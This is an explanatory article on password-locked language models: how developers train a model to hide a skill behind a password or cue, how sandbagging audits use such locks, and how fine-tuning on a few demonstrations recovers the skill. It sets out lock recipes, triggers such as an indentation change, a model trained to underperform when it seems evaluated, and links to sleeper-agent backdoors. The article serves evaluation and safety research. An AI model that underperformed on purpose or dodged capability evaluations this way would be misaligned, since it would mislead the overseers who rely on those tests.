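# Stored but unexpressed capabilities in trained models: password-locking and recovery by fine-tuning

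## What a model can do and what it shows

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. A model has a capability if it can give good answers across a representative set of inputs for some task, but it can have a capability without showing it. This worries people who test models for dangerous skills before release, because a test records only what the model showed during the test. Researchers study this problem by deliberately building models that hide a skill (some answer well only when the prompt contains a set password) and then measuring how little further training is needed to bring the skill back. Skills can also come back in models that developers trained to refuse certain requests or forget certain material. It is hard to tell whether a skill was there all along or came from the further training.

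Psychologists ran into the same problem with rats. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. Tufts University's teaching handout *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits the experiment with discovering that learning and performance are distinct. One group found food in the goal box every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only slightly over 17 days, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The third group found no food for ten days, then found it every day from day 11. On day 12 its errors dropped sharply, and it did as well as the group rewarded every day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* adds that the improvement lasted.

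One meal can't have taught them the maze, because the always-fed rats had improved gradually over many meals. A rat that learned only from food should have improved only slightly by day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten hungry days and did not use it until they had a reason to. On this view, learning is a change in what the animal knows, and performance is what it does on a given run. Psychologists call learning that does not show in performance latent learning.

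The meal did teach the rats that the box had food in it. The drop on day 12 needed both this new fact and the old knowledge of the layout, and the same mixture appears with language models. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reviews later maze studies and points out that how much the unrewarded days help also depends on how the animals spent them. None of this requires a view about what a rat's knowledge consists of. That is useful because Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 paper through later cognitive psychology distorts it.

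### How training changes a model

The core of a language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. The function takes in text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Surrounding software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

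A prompt is the text given to a model. It might be a bare question, or it might assign the model a role or include worked examples, and the same model can do much better with one wording than with another. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin therefore identify the model with the core function and treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to spot forged vases.

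Training changes the weights. Developers first train a model on general text (pretraining) and then train it further on something narrower (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to make those answers more probable. Each worked correct answer is called a demonstration. The algorithm does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the supplied answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of about one in a thousand gives a loss of ten bits.

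In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. A person or a program scores them (in the simplest case, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score contains much less information about how to do the task than a worked answer does. But if the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing for training to reinforce.

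### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

The best vocabulary for this subject comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), who define it informally in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because they knew of no rigorous account. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. Whether it does so can depend on small details of the prompt. They cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Someone who tested such a model only with that introduction would underestimate what it can do.

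A model has a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability themselves. For example, if the task is translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because a model could get every word right by looking it up. A prompt that contains ten French words with their translations falls between the two. It supplies the answers for those ten words, but for the thousands of other words in the test it only makes the task clear, so the model must get those translations from somewhere other than the prompt.

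A capability that a model has is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. A password-locked model can therefore have a capability that is hidden from an outside auditor but not from the person who set the password.

Under these definitions, failing to elicit a capability is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. If an evaluator tries two hundred prompts and gets only bad answers, another prompt might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise note that it is difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability.

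### Why "stored" is needed as well

Whether a model possesses a capability depends on whether some prompt brings it out. Possession covers what an outsider could get from a model by sending it text, and what the model could do on its own if it were pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly exclude capabilities that no prompt brings out but that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Anyone who has the weights, or permission to fine-tune, could use those capabilities. If the weights are public, that means anyone with a suitable computer.

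Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, give a reason to think that a model can retain a capability it no longer shows. They fine-tuned models until, by every behavioural sign, the models appeared to have lost the ability to model stories with a plot twist. When trained on twist stories again, these models regained the ability from far less data than a control model needed.

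So a further notion is useful. A capability is stored in a model if the weights hold it in such a way that far less training restores good performance than a model without it would need. The definition has the same shape as the argument about the rats, with the always-fed group's slow early progress as the standard of comparison. (Psychologists who study forgetting have long measured something similar, the savings when a person relearns old material.)

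"Far less" makes this a matter of degree, and the result also depends heavily on the comparison model. A model that knows Spanish well would probably learn French vocabulary faster than one that knows only English, but nobody would conclude that it already had French stored. A good comparison model has to match the model under study in everything except the capability itself, which is hard to arrange.

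Harding and Sharadin come close to the same idea from a different premise. They count a fine-tuned model as strictly a different model from the original, so its success is not the original model's success. But they allow that if the fine-tuning needed very little computation compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of fine-tuning required could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

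### Would it succeed if it tried?

They think machine-learning practitioners already use a rough definition, by which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This is close to the definition of possession without the word "reasonable". They object that success can be a coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

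Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They say a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. In other words, the model would succeed if it "tried", though they don't mean that it has a will or intentions. Their test is behavioural. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task (23 becomes 24) and stay the same when the change doesn't matter ("what is the sum of" replaces "what is"). The model instructed to always print 57 fails this test because it also prints 57 for 24 + 34.

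An evaluator can apply the same kind of test to the dictionary prompt by putting a wrong translation in the dictionary. A model that is only looking words up will repeat the mistake, which gives the evaluator grounds beyond intuition for calling the prompt unreasonable.

Some models are trained not to try certain tasks. The account works well, up to a point, when such a model refuses. Many developers fine-tune with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers using people's preferences between them, and one result is that the model declines harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin say that for most capabilities this training leaves the conditional as it was and lowers only how often the model tries. If so, a refusal is not evidence of inability. That seems right, and it fits the fact that carefully worded prompts often get past refusals.

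A difficulty arises if the training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt the task, a case Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. They think one would want to say that the ability is gone, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. (In a footnote they doubt whether that conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin.) They mention a possible repair, borrowed from philosophical work on human abilities, which adds the requirement that the model be likely to do something that would lead to success. With the repair, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability. If a handful of fine-tuning examples then restores the skill in full, the result counts as a new model with a new ability. That is consistent, but it omits the most important fact about the old model for someone deciding whether it is safe to publish the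 weights, which is how little fine-tuning it took to turn it into the new one.

Their evaluation procedure discards every output on which the model wasn't trying and checks success on the rest, so if the model never tries, there are no outputs left to check.

A model trained to give bad answers is even harder to assess than one trained to refuse. Refusals are easy to recognise, since "I can't help with that" reads the same whichever harmful question came before it. A password-locked model without its password imitates a weaker model, which Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned to make a meaningful attempt at the task. Its answers may change when the problem changes and stay the same when the question is reworded, so by the behavioural test it could easily count as trying and failing. A model doing the task badly would produce much the same outputs as one imitating a model that does it badly.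 Anyone who has the password can tell which it is, because the password supplies background conditions under which the model tries and succeeds. Without the password, the test gives the wrong result. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't always decide what best explains an output and that evaluators may have to look inside the model, and in this case their account depends mostly on that concession.

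An evaluator can test whether a capability is "stored" without deciding what the model is trying to do. The evaluator trains the model and a comparison model on the same data and counts the examples each one needs.

### Elicited or retaught

When a model does badly on a task and then does well after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have elicited a capability the model already stored. It may instead have retaught the capability, meaning that the new training data supplied it. Both cases can produce the same low score before fine-tuning and the same high score after it.

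One reason Greenblatt and colleagues give for building password-locked models is that experimenters can confirm the capability is there by typing the password and watching the model use it. Earlier work had shown that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training, but it wasn't clear whether the fine-tuning had elicited hidden capabilities or put them back. Even with a locked model, successful fine-tuning doesn't strictly prove that the capability was elicited. A large enough set of demonstrations could reteach the task to a model that already had it stored, so the size and content of the training set still matter.

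Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, take up the distinction in general terms. A latent capability may look exactly like an absent one until somebody trains the model, they point out, and curves of accuracy or loss rise or fall with more data either way. They also say why it matters: a latent capability may be within reach of people with little data and little computing power, while teaching a new one sets a higher and more predictable barrier. They propose to measure how much usable information about the task the training moved from the data into the weights. The recipe is to note the loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it, add these up, and subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of fresh answers:

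excess description length = (sum of the losses at first sight) − (number of answers × average loss of the final model on new ones)

In a hypothetical example, two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 1 bit. The first drops to 1 bit after 5 answers, so its excess loss is 2 bits on each of those answers, or 10 bits in total. The second drops after 500 answers, for a total of 1,000 bits. The models match at the start and end of training, but by this measure the second got a hundred times as much information from the training data.

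A small total doesn't prove that the capability was stored, however. Donoway and colleagues work through simplified cases in which a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. If the task is only to determine which of a few simple rules applies, one example can teach it from scratch. They also distinguish learning the answer format from learning the skill. A model may score badly only because the grader doesn't accept the form of its answers, and the first few examples then produce a quick jump in score that has little to do with the underlying skill. Needing very few examples is therefore stronger evidence of storage when the task involves more to learn. Five examples can fully teach a model to answer in capital letters, but if a model learns to translate five thousand other French words from five word pairs, the pairs can't have supplied those translations.

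Most real cases are probably a mix of recovering stored abilities and learning new ones, as the rats' case was. For example, a model might have stored French nouns but never learned the verbs. Fine-tuning it on five hundred word pairs that include both would bring back the nouns almost at once and teach it some of the verbs, but a single accuracy figure would combine the two gains. Separating them requires training a second model, one that knows neither the nouns nor the verbs, on the same pairs for comparison.

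## How a password-locked model is built

To test whether fine-tuning brings back hidden capabilities, experimenters need a model that they know is hiding one. Roger (2023), in *Password-locked models*, proposed building such models deliberately by locking capabilities behind a password. He had two uses in mind. Evaluators could find out how well their tests work on a model that isn't trying, and auditors could learn how well an organisation might hide what its models can do. (Greenblatt and colleagues compare this kind of hiding to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions.)

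Roger tried password-locking on small models that added one-digit numbers and wrote out each step. For sums of two to six numbers, the training examples always showed correct working. For sums of seven to ten numbers, the working was correct only if the prompt contained the password. Without the password, it left out every number after the sixth. Half of the examples contained the password.

One reason to train the lock into a model, given in the discussion under the post, is that an auditor couldn't tell from the weights that the model was password-locked. Ordinary software could instead check for the password and pass each query to a good model or a bad one, but an auditor with access to the code would see that check.

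### A strong policy and a weak one

Roger invented the mistakes in his addition examples. Greenblatt and colleagues took theirs from a weaker model, so the locked model's bad answers look more like real attempts. Their method starts with a strong policy that supplies the good answers and a weak policy that supplies the poor ones. A policy is a rule for answering prompts, usually just a model.

For the programming task, the strong policy is Deepseek-7B-Coder, a code model with about seven billion weights, fine-tuned on solutions written by GPT-4 to make the hidden capability as good as possible. The weak policy comes from Pythia-1B, which has about one billion weights. Without further training, Pythia-1B often doesn't meaningfully attempt the problem, so it is fine-tuned to imitate the strong policy. It then writes programs, though still bad ones. The stated justification for this step is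 that someone testing a model can usually provide at least poor examples of the behaviour they want.

The model to be locked is a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder. It starts from the same weights as the strong policy, so it should be able to learn to answer equally well.

Greenblatt and colleagues also split the problems between stages, using 10% to train the weak policy, 40% for locking, 30% for later attempts at recovery and 20% for testing. They therefore try to unlock the model with problems that were not used to lock it.

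### The training set

The locked model learns by supervised fine-tuning on a dataset with two halves:

D_lock = {(x, y) | x ~ P, y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) | x ~ P, y ~ π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem drawn from a pool P, y is an answer sampled from one of the policies, and pwd is the text of the password. The plus sign joins pieces of text, and ∪ combines the two halves. Each bare problem comes with an answer from the weak policy, and each problem with the password before and after it comes with an answer from the strong policy.

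The default password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no help with programming. Greenblatt and colleagues tried other passwords and found only very minor differences in accuracy.

Suppose a problem asks for a program that reads a list of whole numbers and prints the second-largest distinct value. The weak policy might write a program that sorts the list and prints the second number from the end. Given 3, 7 and 7, this program wrongly prints 7. In the weak half of the data, the model trains on the problem followed by this faulty program. In the strong half, it trains on the same problem between two copies of the password, followed by a program that removes the duplicates first and correctly prints 3.

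The loss counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to respond to the password but not to write it. Training goes through the problems eight times, each time with newly sampled answers from both policies.

The weak half also includes wrong passwords, which the formula leaves out. Greenblatt and colleagues add a wrong password to 80% of the weak samples and give the other 20% no password. If the weak half contained only bare problems, the model could learn to answer well whenever a problem came with any extra sentence. The wrong passwords include remarks about swordfish, chess openings and strings of random characters. Some are close to the real password, such as a request to be careful when reading the questions. For example, the second-largest-number problem might appear with a remark about swordfish and still have the faulty program as its answer.

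### Checking the lock

After training, the experimenters test the model on the held-back problems with and without the password. Accuracy is the proportion of problems it answers correctly when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In the programming task, a program counts as correct if it produces the reference output within half a second.

Greenblatt and colleagues built locks for four main tasks:

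| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weaker model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (the MMLU dataset) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

For the task of explaining faulty programs, the strong policy was also trained with reinforcement learning. For the multiple-choice questions, the answer key served as the strong policy. Each of these prompts began with an example question and its correct answer, so the locked model had to learn to answer badly even right after a good example.

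A locked model's score with the password gives experimenters a known level of ability to compare with its score without the password. An ordinary model has no such reference, so a low score doesn't show whether it could do better. If a locked model solves 10% of a set of programming problems without its password and 50% with it, it can solve at least half of them. Experimenters can also use the two scores to measure how well an unlocking method works. A method that raises accuracy without the password from 10% to 40% recovers 30 of the 40 points between the scores, a recovery fraction of 0.75.

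Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made this check a rule when they built models for another team to examine. Their locked models stood in for models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their true ability on an evaluation. The password had to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and it could not contain hints about how to solve the task. The researchers had no corresponding test for whether a capability was gone. If fine-tuning made an honest model worse, they couldn't rule out that it had learned to hide something, so they allowed honest models to lose at most 5 points.

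### Other triggers

Greenblatt and colleagues also built models with a different password for each domain, such as one for algebra and another for geometry. The model gives a strong answer only when the password matches the domain of the problem, so a geometry problem with the algebra password gets a weak answer. These locks worked less well than single-password locks, with higher accuracy without the password and lower accuracy with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with the difficulty levels of the mathematics problems.

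A problem's language and notation can also serve as the trigger. In one version, the model imitates the strong policy on mathematics problems in English and the weak policy on problems in Spanish with a plainer notation for formulas. This version lacks the ground truth described above, because locking doesn't train the model on correct answers in Spanish and no password makes it produce them. Its good answers in English suggest that it can do the mathematics, but they don't directly measure how well it could do in the other format.

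Taylor and colleagues chose triggers that would be hard to find. One of their models, Oak, underperforms on cybersecurity exercises that let it use software tools. The prompt normally indents its list of tools by four spaces, and indenting the list by two spaces instead unlocks the model.

### What the weak answers look like

Both of Taylor and colleagues' locked models started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learned to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One, Oak, trained on answers sampled from the smaller model. The other, Cedar, learned to match the smaller model's probability for every possible next token, which provides much more information. If the smaller model gives "6" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 30%, a sampled answer contains only one token at that position, while Cedar learns both probabilities.

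Matching probabilities helped Cedar's imitation carry over to tasks outside its training. For example, one question of a kind Cedar had not trained on lists instruments and furniture and asks how many instruments there are. With the password, Cedar correctly answers 11. Without it, Cedar counts five trombones as one, includes the chairs and answers 8. The smaller model makes similar mistakes and answers 6.

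Greenblatt and colleagues first taught the multiple-choice model to give good answers when the password was present by training it to match the probabilities of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The resulting lock was fragile, because even fine-tuning on a few of the weak policy's answers raised accuracy. They then trained on the answer key instead, which gave a more robust lock.

A model trained to imitate a weaker one may not reproduce its pattern of mistakes. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a smaller one, without any password, and adjusted the strength of the effect to reach chosen scores. On multiple-choice questions, they came within 1.9 points of their targets on average. But when they pushed the score far down, up to 97% of the new errors fell on a single answer letter. Even at the smaller model's own accuracy,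 the most common letter had a 46% share, compared with 27% for the smaller model, a difference an auditor could notice by counting letters. Locks on multiple-choice questions therefore need a check on the errors as well as the score. The errors were much more natural when the main model had to call software tools.

Some locks cover knowledge that evaluators worry about. Van der Weij and co-authors locked Mistral-7B on a version of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reused this model and report that its makers trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

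Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used LoRA to lock eleven models on school science questions and also built locks on WMDP. They describe accuracy without the password as near chance, which is about 0.25 for questions with four options. However, the gap between unlocked and locked accuracy on the science questions ranges from 0.77 to 0.98 across the models, and a gap of 0.98 means locked accuracy is at most 0.02. A model can score that far below chance only by using information about the right answer to avoid it, so the low score is itself a sign of hidden knowledge. Their programming locks avoid this problem by imitating TinyLlama-1.1B, an actual weak model.

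### Locks made in other ways

Le and colleagues also made a lock by reinforcement learning, which, unlike supervised fine-tuning, doesn't show a model exactly which bad answers to give. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for wrong answers when the prompt suggested that it was being evaluated and for right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of this cue during training and tested the model with wordings it had not seen. Accuracy was 0.85 without the cue and 0.04 with it.

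This is closer to the behaviour that worries evaluators, since the model performs well by default and badly when it appears to be under test. The new wordings also show that the lock doesn't depend on one memorised phrase. But the experimenters chose the condition and rewarded the model for underperforming, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to do this by itself. The score of 0.04 is again far below chance.

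Most locks are added to a model that has already learned the task. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that this might make the locks unusually shallow, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. So they also trained very small models from scratch on locked data. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. For example, one function might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the next might turn that into 0 0 7 9. The weak policy treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing, so if the second function is one of these, it leaves 0 9 0 7 unchanged. These models, which never had an unlocked stage, were somewhat harder to unlock.

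Some researchers go further and add training that disrupts a locked model's internal processing when the password is missing.

### Backdoors and Sleeper Agents

A password-locked model resembles a model with a backdoor, also called a Trojan. Usually, an attacker creates a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data so that a secret trigger makes the model misbehave. Many defences assume that developers can search the training data for these examples. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, drops this assumption and uses backdoored models to represent deceptive behaviour that might arise in some other way.

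The password in a password-locked model is a trigger that releases good behaviour, and the aim is to get that behaviour without the trigger. Roger and Greenblatt call these models "reverse backdoors" because the trigger in a backdoored model, such as those in *Sleeper Agents*, releases bad behaviour, which researchers want to prevent even when the trigger is present.

Someone trying to repair a sleeper agent without knowing its trigger sees only good behaviour and can't directly check whether the bad behaviour has gone, whereas someone trying to unlock a password-locked model sees poor answers on every ordinary prompt, and can train on those prompts and check whether the answers improve. But many defences against backdoors don't work for unlocking. Roger pointed out in 2023 that they often try to remove a model's unusual behaviour, but in a locked model that behaviour is the good performance,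 which the evaluator wants on every prompt.

### How natural cases may differ

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locks may differ from capabilities that become hidden in other ways. A password-locked model can follow the simple rule of answering well if the password is present. A model whose capability is hidden for other reasons might respond to its situation in much more complicated ways, and its internal computations might differ too. Training that easily breaks the simple rule might not work on such a model.

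A locked model has also trained on many strong answers to exactly this kind of problem. Even when it is very unlikely to give one without the password, a strong answer may still be easier to elicit than it would be in a natural case. Roger and Greenblatt contrast this with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, which might have to work out the good answer without having seen examples. They expect that locked models may therefore need fewer demonstrations, though they add that future schemers might learn faster in general.

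Another difference is that the weak policy still attempts the task, so it may occasionally produce a good program that reinforcement learning can reward. A model with a naturally hidden capability might never produce one.

Roger and Greenblatt also point out that a locked model does not control what it learns from further training. If training on algebra problems also improves its geometry, the model does nothing to prevent that. A scheming model might try to limit what it learned to the problems it was being trained on, so they think their results on how unlocking spreads between domains could be too optimistic.

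Besides training a simple lock, a company that wanted to deceive auditors could probably rig the fine-tuning that auditors use to look for hidden capabilities. The 2024 study doesn't cover this. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to stop clever prompts from getting past their locks, so they consider these models a poor test of methods that rely on prompting alone.

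## Recovery by fine-tuning on a few correct answers

In *Password-locked models*, Roger predicted that fine-tuning on high-quality answers would remove a lock "extremely quickly", and he thought that removing it on one task might remove it on others. His experiments used reinforcement learning, so he left both ideas for later work. Greenblatt and colleagues tested them in 2024 and found good support for both. On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, training on a single correct answer often restored most of the hidden performance.

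### How the experiments worked

The experimenters act as an evaluator who can fine-tune the model but doesn't know the password. They train the locked model on some correct answers to problems from the 30% set aside for recovery, then test it without the password on the 20% kept for testing. The ceiling is the locked model's accuracy with the password.

The demonstrations mostly come from sources other than the strong policy. GPT-4 wrote the answers used for programming and mathematics. For critiques, which explain what is wrong with a program, the demonstrations are the explanations GPT-4 wrote when it inserted the mistakes. For multiple-choice questions, they are letters from the answer key, which also supplied the answers the model was hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided the strong policy's own answers because a real evaluator wouldn't know which good answers the model could most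 easily imitate. The two sources are most clearly separate in mathematics, where the strong policy is Deepseek-7B-Math itself. In programming, the strong policy had already trained on GPT-4's programs, so the demonstrations closely resemble the hidden answers.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few examples worked best with many passes over them. They used 256, 512 or 1,024 passes for one demonstration, 32, 64 or 128 for eight, and one, two or four for 256 or more. For each task and number of examples, they report whichever of the three settings gave the best average accuracy on the test problems, which probably inflates the reported accuracy slightly. To choose a setting the same way, an evaluator would need a set of problems with checkable answers as well as the one demonstration.

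Each result averages three runs with different random seeds, all tested at temperature 0, which means always picking the highest-scoring token. Three runs give only a rough idea of how much a result varies, which matters most when the model is fine-tuned on a single example. For the tasks with long answers, each run took only about an hour on one graphics processor.

### One example or a few hundred

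On the mathematics problems, the locked model solves about 3% without its password and about 45% with it. Fine-tuning it on a handful of GPT-4's solutions closes most of that gap. Krasheninnikov (2024) put the number of solutions at eight in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the work. On all the tasks except multiple choice, fine-tuning on 512 examples did little better than fine-tuning on four.

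Reteaching can't plausibly explain this. The mathematics problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and more, and the test problems are all new, so eight worked solutions can't contain the methods the model needs. Learning the answer format also doesn't fully explain the gain, because the lock trains the model to attempt each problem in roughly the strong policy's style. The weak policy provides a rough comparison. It is Pythia-1B trained on the strong policy's answers to 1,250 problems, a tenth of the total, and a locked model that imitates it solves only about 3%. Pythia-1B is much smaller and knows far less mathematics to begin with, so the comparison isn't matched, but it does show that correct answers alone don't produce the skill in a model that lacks the background.

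Fine-tuning needed a few hundred examples to recover performance on multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. Krasheninnikov said that each multiple-choice example provides "basically just one token of information".

If the only training example is a biology question whose answer is C, the model can fit it perfectly by learning to answer C more often or by memorising that question. Neither change makes it better at other questions. Choosing among four equally likely letters conveys only two bits, so it takes many examples before "give the right answer" becomes the easiest rule that fits them all. Some examples hardly help, because the locked model already gets about 35% of the questions right. By contrast, a worked solution to an algebra problem may run to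 hundreds of tokens and differ from the weak policy's attempt in many places. The model already produces text like that when it sees the password, and switching to that behaviour is probably a smaller change to the weights than memorising the solution token by token.

The multiple-choice runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, so each update changed the weights less. That may explain part of the difference, but a model can't learn the facts needed for thousands of questions across dozens of subjects from a few hundred answer letters.

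When Greenblatt and colleagues put one to ten of the same solved mathematics problems before the question in a prompt, the model still answered badly, even though the locking had not trained it to resist such prompts. Two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions) also failed, as did paraphrases of the password. Only close copies of the password worked, such as versions with typing errors or missing punctuation. So an evaluator who has a few good demonstrations and is allowed to fine-tune the model could find a capability that they would miss if they only put the demonstrations in a prompt.

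Greenblatt and colleagues tried six models as the weak policy, with between 400 million and seven billion weights, and the number of demonstrations needed stayed about the same. They also tried a weak policy that draws tokens from a fixed random distribution, so that without the password the model writes gibberish. Demonstrations unlocked this model only slightly less efficiently, even though the locked model makes no attempt at the task that training could gradually improve.

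A lock that gave every token a nearly equal chance did not fully hide the capability. Even a slight remaining preference for the correct token gave it the highest score, and the model then answered correctly.

### When the demonstrations are imperfect

On the critique task, accuracy rose quickly with the first few reference critiques and then stopped well below the ceiling, however many more the model trained on. When Greenblatt and colleagues used critiques written by the strong policy instead, accuracy came very close to the ceiling, so the lock wasn't causing the plateau. They had trained the strong policy with reinforcement learning, which produces better critiques than imitating the reference ones does, and they suspect that the model can't imitate the reference critiques well. An evaluator with only the reference critiques might have mistaken the plateau for the model's limit.

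Demonstrations that contain mistakes cause a similar problem. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a model weaker than the hidden capability. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceiling, and more examples didn't fix it. The likely reason for the improvement over Llama-7B is that its particular errors are hard to copy exactly. (Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model trained by a weaker one ends up better than its teacher.)

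Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 tested for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had a hidden capability that exceeded the earlier model's, this training might have brought out only part of it.

They also trained a model with two passwords. One releases the strong behaviour, the other releases the behaviour of a middling model, and with no password the model imitates the weak one. When they fine-tuned this model on the middling model's answers, it matched that model's accuracy faster and more closely than an ordinary locked model did. The experiment is small, but it shows how an evaluator who fine-tunes on mediocre demonstrations could bring out a mediocre level of performance that the model had already learned, while its better performance stays hidden.

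### Other subjects and other passwords

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on all the domains. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and, separately, by difficulty. They divided the multiple-choice questions into biology, law and business, science and technology, and the rest. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics and tried to unlock it with examples from only one of the two.

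Unlocking spread beyond the kinds of problems used for training. In mathematics, training on one topic worked as well as training on all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since a few examples had already unlocked the whole set. They were more surprised that unlocking spread between multiple-choice subjects and between programming and mathematics. How well it spread between the multiple-choice subjects depended on which one was used for training. One explanation they offer is that the model represents "the correct answer" more prominently than "the correct answer in biology", so training on correct biology answers strengthens its general tendency to answer correctly.

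Fine-tuning on mathematics demonstrations restored the model's programming performance, which is good evidence that it elicited stored capabilities. A geometry problem and a Python program have little content in common, so the demonstrations can't reteach a model to program, though they can make it stop imitating a weak programmer.

In models with a separate password for each domain, training on one domain unlocked the others about as well as in models with a single password, even with as few as four demonstrations (sixteen for multiple choice). This is a harder test because a model with separate passwords could in principle unlock one domain while keeping the others locked.

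The strength of this evidence depends on how well the separate locks suppressed performance. The table gives approximate accuracy without a password, before any attempt at unlocking.

| Domains | One password for all | A password for each |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by topic | 3% | 3% |
| Mathematics by difficulty | 4% | 31% |
| Multiple choice by subject | 35% | 39% |
| Programming and mathematics | 5% | 5% |

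When each difficulty level had its own password, the model already solved 31% of the mathematics problems without any password, so there was much less left to unlock. The locks on mathematics topics and on programming plus mathematics were as tight as the single-password locks, and they provide most of the evidence for unlocking across passwords.

The lock also spreads to topics left out of its training data. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, trained a lock on algebra and geometry problems but no number theory, and without the password the model still did badly on number theory. They then fine-tuned it on number theory demonstrations to test whether the lock was weaker there. The model needed about as many examples as one locked on every topic, so an evaluator can't count on finding a subject the lock doesn't affect.

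Locked models may be easy to unlock only because they have trained on so many good answers. Another variation partly tests this by using the problem's language as the trigger, so that the model never saw a correct Spanish answer during locking. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations still got it to solve the Spanish problems, and the same was true with the languages swapped. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model had seen many correct solutions in English.

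### Training on bad answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak policy. A locked model already answers like the weak policy when the prompt lacks the password, so this training should change nothing. But on two of the four tasks, training on a few weak answers raised accuracy slightly. Training on many weak answers didn't have this effect.

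The paper describes the effect as spurious and reports several attempts to remove it by strengthening the locks. Only the switch to the answer key in the multiple-choice lock worked reliably. The main experiments also train a model many times over on very few examples, so some of the improvement there might come from the repetition rather than the correct answers. It can't be a large part, since the gains from weak answers are small compared with those from good answers and are largest with four times as many passes as the main experiments use.

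I would expect a control like this to count against the claim that the capability was stored, but

 the weak answers are mostly wrong, so they can't have taught the model the right ones. Whatever improvement they caused must have come from something already in the weights. A plausible reading is that going over a few examples hundreds of times disturbs the weights in a fairly haphazard way, and that the rule "answer badly unless the password is present" is more delicate than the skill it hides. If so, these locks are somewhat unstable, and part of the ease of unlocking reflects weak locks as well as effective training.

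Some locks are harder to break. Le and colleagues added random noise to the weights of their eleven locked models and recovered at most 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy.

### Locks learned from the start

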